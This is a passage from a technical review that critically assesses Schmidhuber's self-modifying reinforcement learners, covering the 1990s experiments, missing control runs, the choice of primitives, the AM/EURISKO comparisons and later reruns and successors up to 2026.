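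Both parts of the curve have simpler explanations. At the start, about one random instruction in 1,200 earns a reward by writing x + y into work cell 6. The learner must wait for five rewards after each burst, so IncProb has no effect for about 6,000 instructions. Once the learner earns a reward about every ten instructions, the wait shrinks to about 50 instructions. The number of changes per million cycles could then rise nearly a hundredfold even if the chance of drawing IncProb stayed the same.

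This explanation works only if the plot leaves out the IncProbs that had no effect. The paper doesn't make this clear, but the total of 500,000 suggests that the plot omits them. At the starting probability of 1/7, the learner would draw that many IncProbs in its first 3.5 million cycles, well under one percent of the run.

Self-modification declines near the end because the probabilities in each cell must sum to 1. A cell that holds Mul with a probability of 0.994 has only 0.006 left for the other six numbers, so IncProb becomes rare there whether or not modifying itself less helps the learner. Any learner that settled on a good program in this machine would show the same decline.

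The toy problems of 1994 strengthen these doubts, because the frequency of changes fell early on instead of rising. In one, the learner made 36,729 changes in its first million steps, 9,045 in the second million and about 4,000 per million after ten million steps. Schmidhuber wrote that the system soon "preferred" to make fewer changes. If an early rise and an early fall can both be interpreted as the learner finding the right frequency, neither is good evidence that it did.

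### Where the changes went

A learner that adjusts only how often it makes changes is tuning a setting. Schmidhuber and colleagues saw the main novelty in the learner concentrating its changes on "promising" parts of the policy. They published the final policy, so this claim can be partly checked. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the machine drew IncProb by accident on each line, calculated by applying the formula for IncProb's target to that line's arguments.

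| Program cells | Most probable instruction | Work cell 6 afterwards | Probability of the instruction | Effect of an accidental IncProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Sub(2, 1, 6) | z − y | 0.994 | favours 6 in cell 15 |
| 4–7 | Sub(0, 6, 6) | x + y − z | 0.994 | favours 6 in cell 6 |
| 8–11 | Mul(6, 6, 6) | (x + y − z)² | 0.994 | favours 6 in cell 48 |
| 12–15 | Mul(6, 6, 6) | (x + y − z)⁴ | 0.994 | favours 6 in cell 48 |
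| 16–19 | Mul(6, 6, 6) | (x + y − z)⁸ | 0.869 | favours 6 in cell 48 |
| 20–23 | JumpHome | unchanged | 0.848 | – |

The program consists of five arithmetic instructions and a jump. Multiplying the published probabilities of the instructions and their arguments gives a chance of about 73 percent that all five arithmetic instructions come out as intended in a given pass. After a failed pass, the learner usually jumps back to the start and tries again.

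The program contains no learning instruction. In the first four lines, the arithmetic instruction has the highest probability the machine allows, so the probability of IncProb is at its minimum of 0.001. Learning instructions may still have been useful earlier in the run, since a learner that has solved its last task benefits from no longer changing. A policy from the middle of the run would be more informative, but the paper doesn't include one.

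The last column shows why changes concentrated in a few places are weak evidence that the learner has learned where to make them. Cells 9, 10 and 11 supply the arguments for whichever instruction the machine draws at cell 8. When the learner finds that Mul needs the arguments 6, 6 and 6 at cell 8, it also fixes the target of any IncProb drawn there to cell 48, which the program never uses. So a learner that has learned only arithmetic will also concentrate its self-modifications in a few places, most of them irrelevant.

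An accidental IncProb in either of the first two lines makes the program more stable, because cells 15 and 6 are both supposed to hold a 6. A more obvious first line would be Add(0, 1, 6), which computes x + y and solves the first function. But an accidental IncProb there would make a 6 more likely in cell 1, which is supposed to hold a 0, and so would gradually damage the program. SSA may have favoured a program that withstands such accidents, which would be a real, if modest, case of a policy adapting to the way it changes itself. It may equally be a coincidence, and one final policy is not enough to tell which.

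### The toy problems of 1994

The 1994 learner, whose instructions included conditional jumps, first had to write the numbers 0 to 29 into 30 variables, putting each number in the variable with the same address. Every 1,000 steps it received one unit of reward for each correct variable, and all the variables went back to zero. Only one of its 19 instructions could write to the variables.

Schmidhuber ran the learner twice for a billion steps, once normally and once with the probability-changing instructions switched off. Each run took about half a day on a workstation. Without self-modification, the learner collected 1.41 million units of reward, most of them because variable 0 was correct without any action. With self-modification, it collected 18.7 million out of a possible 30 million, and by the end it was getting 23.7 variables right on average.

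The second task was a maze on a grid of 9 by 6 fields, with seven fields blocked and a reward of 100 at the goal. By the end of a billion steps, an average trial took 79.7 steps with self-modification and 12,637 without it. The figures for the run without self-modification are inconsistent. At 12,637 steps per trial, the learner would have reached the goal about 79,000 times and earned a total reward of 7.9 million, but the reported total is 79 million. Depending on which figure is correct, trials were about 160 or about 16 times shorter with self-modification.

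These are the only comparisons between IS with and without self-modification in either the 1994 report or the 1997 paper. They show that the machine learned, but not that it got better at learning, because switching off the probability-changing instructions stops it from learning anything, whether about the task or about how to learn. A learner that improved at mazes under a fixed learning rule would beat a non-learner by a similar margin.

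One of two observations that Schmidhuber offered as signs of something more came from SSA's stack. When the stack had 167 entries during the first task, five were changes to the probability of IncP, the 1994 counterpart of IncProb, in program cell 14, and eight were changes to the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. He suggested that such entries could be interpreted as "learning how to learn".

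These results show that the learner changed its own learning instructions and that SSA kept the changes. They are weaker evidence that the changes helped. There were 19 instructions, so if the learner had picked at random which one to favour or disfavour, about nine of the 167 entries would have been for EndSelfMod, and the actual number was eight. The five changes to IncP in cell 14 are more striking. But the surviving changes clustered in a few cells anyway, and the report doesn't give the total for that cell, so five may not be unusual.

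Progress also came in bursts. After 2.75 million steps in the maze, the learner's shortest trial had taken 83 steps, and it did not beat that record for more than 5 million steps. Between steps 8.04 million and 10.51 million, it broke the record six times, lowering it to 32 steps. Schmidhuber proposed that a "revolutionary" discovery had made a series of smaller improvements possible.

If the discovery had improved how the learner learned, useful changes should have come faster afterwards, but they did not. SSA's stack held changes from 17 bursts of self-modification when the series of records began and from 22 when it ended, which is about two new bursts per million steps, the same rate as before. The records could all have come from one better route, because once a typical trial gets shorter, random variation between trials soon produces several new records in a row.

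Another maze run, with unreliable sensors, fits Schmidhuber's idea better. The learner made only one small improvement in 533 million steps, then broke its record 13 times in about 100 million. Over those 100 million steps, the number of surviving bursts rose from 96 to 137, about four times as fast as before. This is the best sign of compounding in the 1994 report, but SSA also keeps useless changes while reward is speeding up. So faster progress can cause a rise in surviving changes as well as result from it.

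### Keys, doors and pursuit

In 1996 Schmidhuber and colleagues gave IS a much harder problem. Two agents shared an area of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. Agent A had to find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B then had to go through the door, find a second key and open a second door, which cleared the way to the goal. The agents were rewarded only when one of them reached the goal, with 5 units for the agent that touched it and 3 for the other. Each agent could sense the objects relevant to it up to 50 pixels ahead.

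At first the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter, falling to about 5,000 cycles. This result is the mean of four simulations. Several versions of Q-learning failed on the same task. In the abstract of their 1997 book chapter, Schmidhuber and colleagues stress that their learners solved a complex task of this type "solely by self-modifications".

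The result shows that IS could cope with a long chain of actions and a delayed reward. It provides little evidence about recursion, because the task stayed the same. Any successful learner would be expected to show a steady fall in trial length, and Q-learning differs from IS in too many ways to serve as a control. The experiment would also be difficult to reproduce exactly, because, as *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* notes, the group's papers did not fully specify how instructions for sensing particular objects worked.

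*Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Schmidhuber, 1996) describes a pursuit game with three agents, each both predator and prey. An agent received 1 unit of reward for catching its prey and lost 1 when its predator caught it. As each agent learned, the task became harder for the others. According to the 1997 summary, all three stacks tended to keep growing as the agents discovered better strategies for pursuit and escape.

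A growing stack is poor evidence of improvement in a game like this. Every catch adds 1 to one agent's total and takes 1 from another's, so the three totals always add up to zero and the agents cannot all do better over the same period. All three stacks can still grow, because SSA checks the agents at different times and compares each one only with its own past. A match between late agents and copies of early ones would show whether their play had improved, but not how they had learned.

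Two 1998 papers by Zhao and Schmidhuber applied the method to further problems. *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies* used it in a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, but both lose if both do so. *Using the Success-Story Algorithm for Training Animats with Self-Modifying Policies* applied it to simulated animals.

### Two missing control runs

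The 1994 report and the 1997 paper give these comparisons for the experiments:

| Experiment | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 30 numbers, 1994 | 23.7 of 30 correct on average by the end | the same learner unable to learn |
| Grid maze, 1994 | 79.7 steps per trial by the end | the same learner unable to learn |
| Keys and doors, 1996 | trials 60 times shorter | versions of Q-learning |
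| Pursuit, 1996 | growing stacks | none |
| Five functions, 1997 | fifth function almost perfect | an estimate for random search |

All five experiments pass the access test. On published evidence, the three single-agent experiments also pass the use test. The two games almost certainly pass it too, because a learner of this design will change its own learning instructions sooner or later. None of the comparisons can establish benefit, because none includes a learner that can learn but cannot change how it learns.

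One control experiment would fix the frequency of self-modification. The learner could still use IncProb to change its arithmetic, but its chance of drawing IncProb and EndSelfMod would stay the same. For a fair comparison, an experimenter would have to try several fixed frequencies and use the best, much as Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates for adaptive Levin search. If the learner that could change this frequency still reached the fifth function sooner, that ability would have helped.

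The other control would test whether the learner's choice of changes mattered, by replacing them with random changes that SSA would still filter. Whenever the self-modifying learner changed a probability, a second learner would change the probability of a randomly chosen number in a randomly chosen cell.

The random learner might well have succeeded. IncProb can make 343 possible changes, because it can reach 49 cells with seven numbers each. In 500,000 random attempts, the random learner would have tried each change more than 1,400 times. The solution needs at most a few dozen increases for each of its 21 probabilities, so SSA would have had plenty of useful attempts to find. The control would have shown whether SSA could separate them from the harmful ones at a comparable speed.

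Self-modification could plausibly have helped by protecting the program from random changes, which become more dangerous as the program gets better. When 20 cells have to hold the right numbers, most changes to those cells do harm, so a learner that makes fewer changes or directs them elsewhere will keep more of its reward. The harmless targets in the final program are consistent with this explanation. But a simple fixed rule, such as making fewer changes as reward comes in faster, might protect the program just as well. The frozen control would have to include rules of that kind before anyone could credit the learner with discovering something its designers could not easily have supplied.

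Later work has not supplied the missing comparison. The Southampton study, which used IS as a baseline, interpreted the growing number of surviving changes as a sign that its learners were learning to learn. None of the five learners it compared had a frozen or random source of changes. In its 2026 rerun, cybertronai replaced the self-modifying instructions with a standard gradient method and listed random changes as an experiment still to do.

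A more direct test of benefit is to give the final policy and a new one the same unfamiliar function and see which learns it first. The function should share as little as possible with the earlier ones, so that knowing the old solutions doesn't help. The final policy from the 1997 experiment would probably be slower. In most of its program it draws IncProb about once in a thousand instructions, while a new learner draws it once in seven. It would also have trouble recovering. SSA runs a check only after five rewards, and a learner that never finds the right answer gets none, so its old program, with almost no learning instructions, would stay in place.

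## Task size, computing power and the choice of primitives

In the experiments of the 1990s, the researchers picked instructions that suited each task, put the tasks in a helpful order and kept them small enough for a workstation. Even a reader who accepts all the published numbers can therefore question how much of the success was due to the learner, and better control runs would not fully settle the question.

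### Nine instructions for a maze

The large maze of 1997 is the best place to examine the primitives, because the winning program is short enough to rewrite in other languages. Schmidhuber and colleagues openly called the nine instructions the "initial bias provided by the programmer". These instructions are enough for any maze in which the agent never has to turn around in a corridor.

An instruction such as "step forward until the left field is free" combines a movement, a sensor test and a loop. Suppose the agent had to build its walk from single steps and turns instead. It gets seven instructions: step forward, turn left, turn right, three jumps that each go to a chosen line if the field in front, to the left or to the right is blocked, and the original counting jump. The shortest path then takes five lines:

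1. Step forward.
2. If the left field is blocked, go to line 1.
3. Go back to line 1 four times, then continue.
4. Turn left.
5. Go back to line 1 five times.

Each line has a 1/7 chance of getting the right instruction, each of the three jumps has a 1/5 chance of getting the right target line, and each of the two counting jumps has a 1/6 chance of getting the right number. Together these give the program a probability of about 1 in 76 million. The original's probability was about 1 in 3.8 million, so the new version is only about 20 times less likely.

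The counting jump helped much more. Without it, the agent might have one instruction that sets a counter to a number from 1 to 6, one that subtracts 1, and one that jumps to a chosen line if the counter is not zero. With these instructions, a program for the same path needs eight lines. The table also gives each program's length in bits, where n bits correspond to a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ.

| Instructions supplied | Lines | Probability | Bits | Times rarer |
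|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine of 1997 | 4 | 1 in 3.8 million | 22 | – |
| Steps, turns, sensor jumps, counting jump | 5 | 1 in 76 million | 26 | 20 |
| Steps, turns, sensor jumps, a simple counter | 8 | 1 in 790 billion | 40 | 210,000 |
| Steps and turns only | at least 127 | 1 in 4 × 10⁶⁰ or less | 201 or more | 10⁵⁴ |

Several programs in each language do the same job, so the middle ratios could be off by a factor of ten. Levin search takes longer roughly in proportion to how rare the solution is. With single steps and turns as primitives, the original search would have taken about 2 billion steps instead of 97 million, and the researchers gave up on Q-learning after a billion. With the simple counter, the search would have needed about 2 × 10¹³ steps. Schmidhuber reported that his 2002 program search ran one to two million steps per second on a PC. At that speed, solving the maze with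 the simple counter would have taken about five months.

Schaul and Schmidhuber later treated this dependence as a general rule. They took 50 bits as a plausible length for a solution in a general-purpose language, which makes the search take about 10¹⁵ times as long as running the solution. A designer can shorten the program by supplying instructions that suit the problem, but the language then covers fewer problems well. In the extreme case, the language contains a single hand-written program that already solves the task, which leaves nothing to search for. The 1997 maze language is well short of that extreme, but its designers did a good part of the problem-solving when they chose its instructions.

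### Why a constant factor can decide an experiment

The usual reply is that every learner has to start from some primitives, and that the choice matters little in the long run. If languages A and B are both universal, a programmer can write an interpreter for either one in the other. If the interpreter for B written in A takes 40 bits, every program in B has an equivalent in A that is at most 40 bits longer. This limit is the same for small and large problems, so theorists can treat it as a constant and ignore it.

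However, guessing 40 extra bits multiplies the search time by about a trillion. The maze search would grow from 97 million steps to about 10²⁰, which would take roughly two million years at the speed of the 2002 program. Forty bits would also be very short for an interpreter. Schmidhuber himself said that "in the real world, constants do matter," and that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe.

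The reply is stronger for a learner that retains what it has learned. It has to find the interpreter, or any other useful tool, only once, so the computation spent finding it is spread over all later tasks. With enough tasks, a poor set of primitives would hardly matter. But one maze with seven goals, or a set of five arithmetic functions, provides far too few tasks for that.

The argument also requires both languages to be universal, and the nine maze instructions are not. Schmidhuber and colleagues described the arithmetic learner's language as "not quite as general" as the one in a 1995 paper by Schmidhuber. Without its multiplication instruction, the learner could never have produced (x + y − z)², because addition, subtraction and copying can only produce sums and differences of the inputs. With an instruction for eighth powers, the last function would have needed three arithmetic instructions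 instead of five.

The objection that the primitives were tailored to the task is weaker for the 1994 learner. It used the same seventeen general-purpose instructions in both tasks, and Schmidhuber added only a few for each. The keys-and-doors agents of 1996 had more help, including instructions for turning relative to their key, their door or the goal.

### AM and EURISKO

Researchers had already argued about the primitives in two programs by Douglas Lenat. AM, from 1976, started with ideas from set theory, altered short pieces of code that defined mathematical concepts, and kept the results it rated as interesting. It arrived at numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it ran out of discoveries. Lenat blamed its fixed heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, and built EURISKO to discover new heuristics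 by the same method.

Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that heuristics were much harder to modify usefully than AM's concepts. Those concepts were small Lisp programs, and Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a simple change to a useful concept's code often produced another useful concept. The same changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. Lenat got the method working again by designing a new language for heuristics, in which small changes were usually meaningful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown drew a wider lesson about representation and asked "where the meaning really resides" in such discoveries.

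The arithmetic learner of 1997 benefited from a similar fit. It had seven instructions and seven work cells, so any number from 0 to 6 could serve as an instruction or as an argument. Every random sequence of numbers was therefore a program that ran. Its learning instruction was just as safe, since a single use could at most raise one probability by 15 percent. EURISKO, by contrast, could rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, and Lenat reported that this had always resulted in bugs. The later learner's stability came partly from the success-story algorithm (SSA) and partly from an instruction set in which it was almost impossible to write a bug.

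Lenat discovered how much AM depended on Lisp by applying its method to a subject that Lisp suited poorly. Schmidhuber and colleagues also moved their learner between subjects, from arithmetic to mazes and games, but they gave it suitable instructions each time. A closer equivalent of Lenat's test would keep the arithmetic tasks and replace the instructions with less suitable ones, which would make the solutions longer. The method would pass if learning slowed no more than expected from the added length.

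Dietterich (1987) offered a different explanation from Lenat's in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list. He suggested that AM's ways of making new concepts generated so many interesting ones that neither the heuristics nor Lisp mattered much. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose program had rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots and other AM concepts by brute force. Dietterich's main complaint was that nobody had tested any of the explanations, so more than ten years later researchers still did not understand why AM had worked. The same complaint applies to the self-modifying learners. Without a control run that used random changes, nobody can say how much of their success was due to SSA and a well-chosen set of instructions.

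### Task order, difficulty and the probability floor

The designers also helped the learner through their choice of tasks. In the arithmetic experiment, each function after the first needs only one more instruction than the previous one. The second function subtracts z, and each of the next three squares the previous result. Four numbers specify an instruction. If the cells still have equal probabilities, a learner that already has the previous program has a 1 in 2,401 chance of finding the next line, compared with about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁶ for finding all five lines at once.

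The rule for raising the difficulty was crude. It required only that the rate of reward rise by 0.05 over the last two trials. A learner that still behaved at random needed about 1,200 instructions to earn a reward, so one lucky trial of fewer than 20 instructions was probably enough to trigger an increase. About one trial in 60 would be that short by chance. The order of the functions therefore probably helped the learner more than the timing of the increases did.

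The minimum probability of 0.001 kept the learner from fixing any instruction permanently. After the learner has settled on an instruction, each of its four numbers can still change, but a particular alternative comes up only once in a thousand draws. If a new task needs one different number, the learner will therefore find it fairly soon, but if it needs four different numbers in the same instruction, the wait is about 10¹² passes. The minimum works well only if successive solutions are similar, and the designers had made sure that they were. It also limits each number's probability to 0.994, so even a perfectly trained program of 20 numbers goes wrong in about 11 percent of passes.

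Schmidhuber measured the value of task order more directly in 2002, with a program search that could reuse its earlier solutions. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. Although he had raised the probabilities of several useful instructions by hand, a week of searching did not get beyond three disks. He then trained the system on an easier problem, writing a row of ones followed by equally many twos, in the hope of teaching it something about recursion. After that, it found a general solution within about three days. The earlier solution had raised the probability of a suitable program about 2,000-fold.

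He acknowledged that the speed-up used information that someone outside the system had put into the order of the tasks, and that the system could not invent a series of easier tasks for itself. Solving a badly chosen series could even take longer than solving the final task alone.

He defended this, as in 1997, by arguing that the real world provides such help all the time, for instance through teachers. A learner that exploits this help is doing something useful. The argument is a good defence of the experiments as studies of transfer, but it gives less support to a claim of self-improvement, because a learner with a fixed rule would also get faster under a good teacher.

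### A billion steps on a current processor

The five-function experiment took about 940 million instruction cycles. In each cycle, the learner drew up to four random numbers from lists of seven probabilities and then carried out one simple operation. If a well-written program needs 200 clock ticks per cycle, on a processor core with 4 billion ticks per second, each cycle takes 50 nanoseconds and the whole experiment takes 47 seconds. If the estimate of 200 ticks is ten times too low, the experiment takes about eight minutes.

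Schmidhuber wrote in 2020 that the self-modifying learners "worked well in challenging experiments", although computing had been 100,000 times more expensive at the time. Nobody could have run these learners on large problems in 1994, when a billion steps took half a day, so the small scale of the early experiments is not a reason to dismiss the method.

But 100,000 overstates what one such learner could gain from newer hardware. Half a day for a billion steps is 43 microseconds per step, so a single core is now nearly 900 times faster under the assumptions above. Much of the remaining fall in cost comes from parallel computation. Levin search can use parallel hardware because its programs are independent of one another. The maze search with the simple counter would take about 12 days on one core at 50 nanoseconds per step, and a few hours on 64 cores. A learner with a single life has to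 execute its instructions one after another, so extra cores allow more separate runs but don't speed up any one run.

The full factor of 100,000 extends the reach of blind search by only about 17 bits, close to the difference between the original maze program and the one with the simple counter. In the arithmetic language, that is about one and a half more instructions. In his 2002 forecast, Schmidhuber assumed much faster growth in computing power, about 1,000-fold per decade for the same money. At that rate, computing would have become some 60 million times cheaper in 26 years. He expected a billion-fold gain over 30 years to let his system solve the 20-disk puzzle in about a day, without first solving easier tasks or having probabilities raised by hand.

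The evidence partly supports the claim that slow computers kept anyone from finding out how well the method worked. It does not support the stronger claim that the method worked better than slow computers could show. The five-function run stopped because the learner had solved the last function, not because it lacked computing power, and a faster machine would have reached the same point sooner. Harder tasks might have revealed more, but the learner might equally have got stuck on them.

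Limited computing power also doesn't explain the missing control runs. Schmidhuber made two runs for each comparison in 1994, and a third, with the way of learning frozen, would have taken about another half-day. Repeating all three 20 times would have occupied one workstation for a month, which was substantial but feasible. Today the same 60 runs would take less than an hour on a single core.

### What a toy task can prove

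In his 2002 paper, Schmidhuber called the maze problems "toy problems", but a toy task can prove that something is possible. In the 1994 runs, a program that kept changing its own learning instructions ran for a billion steps and collected far more reward than a learner that could not change. Before those runs, a sceptic could reasonably have expected such a program to wreck itself within minutes. One small example is enough to answer that doubt, and a bigger task would add little.

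Small experiments are also easier to check. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that much AI research consisted of large, impressive programs with unclear theoretical content. They used the program AM as their example because its techniques were somewhat obscure. The arithmetic learner, by contrast, has modest results, but its seven instructions and final program are published, so a reader can work out what happens when each line goes wrong.

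A toy task cannot show that gains will continue. AM's early progress was real and much more impressive than anything the self-modifying learners achieved, but it stopped, and someone who had watched only the first part of the run would have had no reason to expect that. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO and traced the failure to steps that could not be repeated. AM used a heuristic called CANONIZE to get from collections of objects to numbers, but never used it again. CANONIZE recognized only a few kinds of similarity, all fixed in advance, and the numbers it produced had no inner structure for it to work on.

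Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless it can build further concepts from its new ones. If it can, the number of concepts within reach grows exponentially with each round, whereas a fixed vocabulary allows only a limited number of combinations. The self-modifying learner meets his condition in one respect, because the probabilities it changes affect its later changes. But it cannot combine several instructions into a new one to build on, so it still had only its original seven instructions after 940 million cycles.

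The machine was also very small. Its 50 program cells had room for 12 instructions, and the final program used six. Even a perfect learner would soon have run out of space, so this experiment could not have shown whether the method's gains would fade or continue.

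## Later reruns, successors and uptake

A study at the University of Southampton later tested the kind of learner used in 1997 with twice as many program cells and on some much harder mazes. Other people have rerun two of the old designs on laptops or built new systems based on the same ideas.

### An outside test of incremental self-improvement

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* tested incremental self-improvement (IS), in the form Schmidhuber published in 1999, in 20 mazes on a 13 by 13 grid. The agent sensed only which of the four neighbouring fields were free. It got a reward of 1 at the goal and was then moved back to a start, with no signal that a trial had ended. The shortest path had 4 to 8 steps in the ten easy mazes and 11 to 30 in the ten hard ones. The researchers ran each learner twice in every maze, and each run was a single life of 5 million steps in an easy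 maze or 80 million in a hard one.

They compared six agents. The first moved at random, and the second was plain IS. The next two were IS learners that could also adjust a small neural network and let it choose moves, and one of them could add units and connections to its network. The fifth was a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), a modern form of Q-learning that uses gradient descent to train a network with LSTM memory cells. The sixth was an IS learner that controlled a DRQN, deciding when to train it and when to use the moves it suggested. The table gives each agent's average reward over its whole life as a share of the best possible.

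| Agent | Easy, fixed start | Easy, varying start | Hard, fixed start | Hard, varying start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| IS | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| IS with a network of fixed size | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| IS with a growing network | 0.312 | 0.314 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| DRQN | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| IS controlling a DRQN | 0.592 | 0.542 | 0.310 | 0.361 |

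Plain IS earned about seven times as much as random moves in the easy mazes, but only about twice as much in the hard ones. If the shortest path has 20 steps, a score of 0.023 means the agent needs about 870 steps to reach the goal.

Plain IS also stopped improving early in the hard mazes. With a fixed start, its score after 80 million steps was 0.025, barely above its lifetime average, and its final policy mostly favoured a single direction. A learner whose improvements compounded should have improved faster over that time, or at least kept improving. The researchers blamed its poor perception, because IS would need a long sequence of simple instructions to do what a neural network does in one pass. The two learners with small networks did keep improving, to final scores between 0.07 and 0.10, so here too much depended on which primitives the designers supplied.

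An appendix compares IS with and without ten extra copies of each of its two instructions for changing probabilities, though the researchers made the comparison for another reason. The copies raised the initial chance of drawing such an instruction about fivefold, from 2 in 19 to 22 in 39. Yet the scores in the hard mazes were almost the same (0.023 either way with a fixed start, and 0.021 against 0.018 with a varying one). Either the learner corrected the frequency of self-modification itself, which would be a modest case of learning how to learn, or the frequency hardly mattered in these mazes. A run with the frequency held fixed would have distinguished between these explanations.

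The IS learner with a DRQN did best in the hard mazes, although its lead over DRQN alone was not statistically significant. Its clearest advantage was that it rarely got stuck. When the start varied, it went without reward in 3 percent of 10,000-step periods, compared with 24 percent for DRQN alone. In dead-end corridors, where the network's action choices were poor, the combined learner used them less often and explored more. That is a sensible use of a self-modifying policy, but the study did not include a simple hand-written rule for comparison, such as ignoring the network after a long spell without reward, which might have worked too.

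The Southampton version also counted only moves as time, so the learner could modify itself without using any, whereas the clock in Schmidhuber's original kept running during self-modification.

### The laptop reruns of 2026

cybertronai's *Schmidhuber Problems* (2026) is a collection of 58 small learning problems from Schmidhuber's papers, rewritten to run on a laptop. Its makers, who publish as cybertronai on the code-sharing site GitHub, finished it in May 2026. Two of the reruns concern the self-modifying learners.

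The first tests the success-story algorithm (SSA) in a 5-by-5 maze. The agent always starts in the centre, and the goal moves from one corner to the next every 200 trials. cybertronai compared a learner with SSA, the same learner without it, and one that started afresh for each goal. The table shows how often each reached the goal in its last 40 trials, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Goal | With SSA | Without SSA | Fresh start |
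|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

SSA helped on average, but only by limiting the damage done by earlier experience. The corners lie in different directions from the centre, so what the agent learned about one goal misled it about the next. The page's main example is a single, unrepresentative seed, in which the learner with SSA always reached the third goal and the learner without it never did. Over ten seeds, the learner with SSA did slightly worse on that goal.

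The most important difference from the 1997 experiments is that a standard gradient method made all the changes in the rerun. The learner could not alter that method, so it fails the access test, as adaptive Levin search did. The rerun also differed in that the goals did not get harder, the maze had only 21 free fields, and the agent lost a little reward with each step.

cybertronai also had to weaken SSA. With the original criterion, the first few trials with each new goal lowered the reward so much that SSA removed nearly everything on the stack. The makers therefore protected each change from testing for its first 200 steps. This confirms in practice that SSA can throw out good changes when a task suddenly becomes harder. The arithmetic learner of 1997 faced less of this problem, since each function turned into the next in 100 small steps.

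The second rerun trained a small network that changes some of its own weights. In each episode, cybertronai showed it all four inputs to a logical function (AND, OR, XOR or NAND) with the correct answers, then tested it on the same inputs without the answers. After 3,000 training episodes, which took about five seconds, the network was right 99.6 percent of the time. The lowest score among eight seeds was 95.0 percent. A network that ignored the examples and always gave the most common answer for each input would score 69 percent, so this one used the examples.

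The network may not have needed to change its weights to do so. By the equations on cybertronai's page, its six hidden units also pass their activations from one step to the next, and these might store which function the network has seen, although cybertronai writes that only the weights can. Younger and colleagues had shown in 2001 that recurrent networks can learn all sixteen two-input functions through activations alone. The network made most of its weight changes while it was seeing the examples, and different functions led to different changes. This is good evidence that it used the weight changes, but only a run with them switched off could show that they helped.

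The design also leaves out the central feature of the 1993 network. The newer network can change only the connections among its hidden units, and those changes disappear after each episode. The weights that decide which connection to change, and by how much, stay fixed while the network runs. cybertronai lists a version with a single, fully changeable matrix as future work and expects it to be much harder to train.

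### A self-referential network that works

Irie and colleagues built such a matrix in 2022. The 1993 network picked out individual weights by their addresses, while theirs can change the whole matrix in one operation. In simplified form, the network does the following at each step with its weight matrix W and input x:

y, k, q, β = Wφ(x)

W ← W + σ(β) · (Wφ(q) − Wφ(k)) ⊗ φ(k)

Here y is the ordinary output, k and q are two patterns the network produces for its own use, and β controls the size of the change. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1, and σ squeezes β into the range from 0 to 1. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another, which gives a table the same size as W.

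The change makes the matrix W's response to k more like its response to q. For example, if φ(k) is 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else, and σ(β) is 0.6, the response to k moves 60 percent of the way towards the response to q. Because W produces k, q and β, each change to W can affect the next one.

Irie and colleagues compared this network with DeltaNet, in which a network whose own weights are fixed after training rewrites the weights of another. DeltaNet can therefore adapt to a task but cannot rewrite the weights that control how it adapts. This comparison is close to the control that the 1990s experiments lacked, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

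| Task | DeltaNet | Self-referential network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Characters, in a sequence that then switches to photographs | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Photographs, after the switch | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six video games on unfamiliar levels (normalized score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

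On single tasks, self-reference made almost no difference. It helped most after a sudden switch to a new kind of image, as one would expect from an ability to change how the system adapts. The advantage in the games was smaller than the spread between runs.

The games provide much stronger evidence that changing weights helps at all. A version of the network that could not modify itself scored only 15.3, though it had almost as many trainable weights. Another version, which could modify itself but lost its changes at regular intervals, scored 16.1. In the game Bigfish, the full network scored about twice as much as the unchanging one when both had trained on all six games, but about the same when both had trained on Bigfish alone. So the changes seem to have helped the network adjust to whichever game it was playing.

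The network could also set how strongly it changed itself, but this strength, σ(β), hardly varied. In the games, it always stayed between 0.50 and 0.65.

Gradient descent, applied from outside, still found the initial weights over 300 million steps of play and trained the layers that processed the images. The network returned to its initial weights after every game episode, so it could not build on its own changes from one episode to the next. Schmidhuber had criticized the 1993 design for losing its changes in the same way. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which later applied the matrix to learning several tasks in a row, also relies on training to find the initial weights.

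Irie and colleagues left measuring self-improvement to future work. Their network passes the access and use tests, and the result after the switch is some evidence of benefit, but the experiments don't test whether its improvements compound.

### Removing the outer learning rule

Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Schmidhuber, describes an attempt to do without gradient descent altogether. Kirsch and Schmidhuber had introduced the method in 2022 under the name fitness monotonic execution. It starts with one or more networks that have random weights and can rewrite all of them, and then repeats three steps:

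1. Choose one of the stored networks, picking those with a higher average reward more often.
2. Run it for a set number of steps while it rewrites itself.
3. Store the changed network alongside the others.

Fitness monotonic execution filters the changes that networks make to themselves, and nobody tells the networks how to change. SSA also filtered a learner's changes to itself, but it kept only one line of descent. Fitness monotonic execution keeps many lines and can return to any of them, which makes it better suited to parallel computers.

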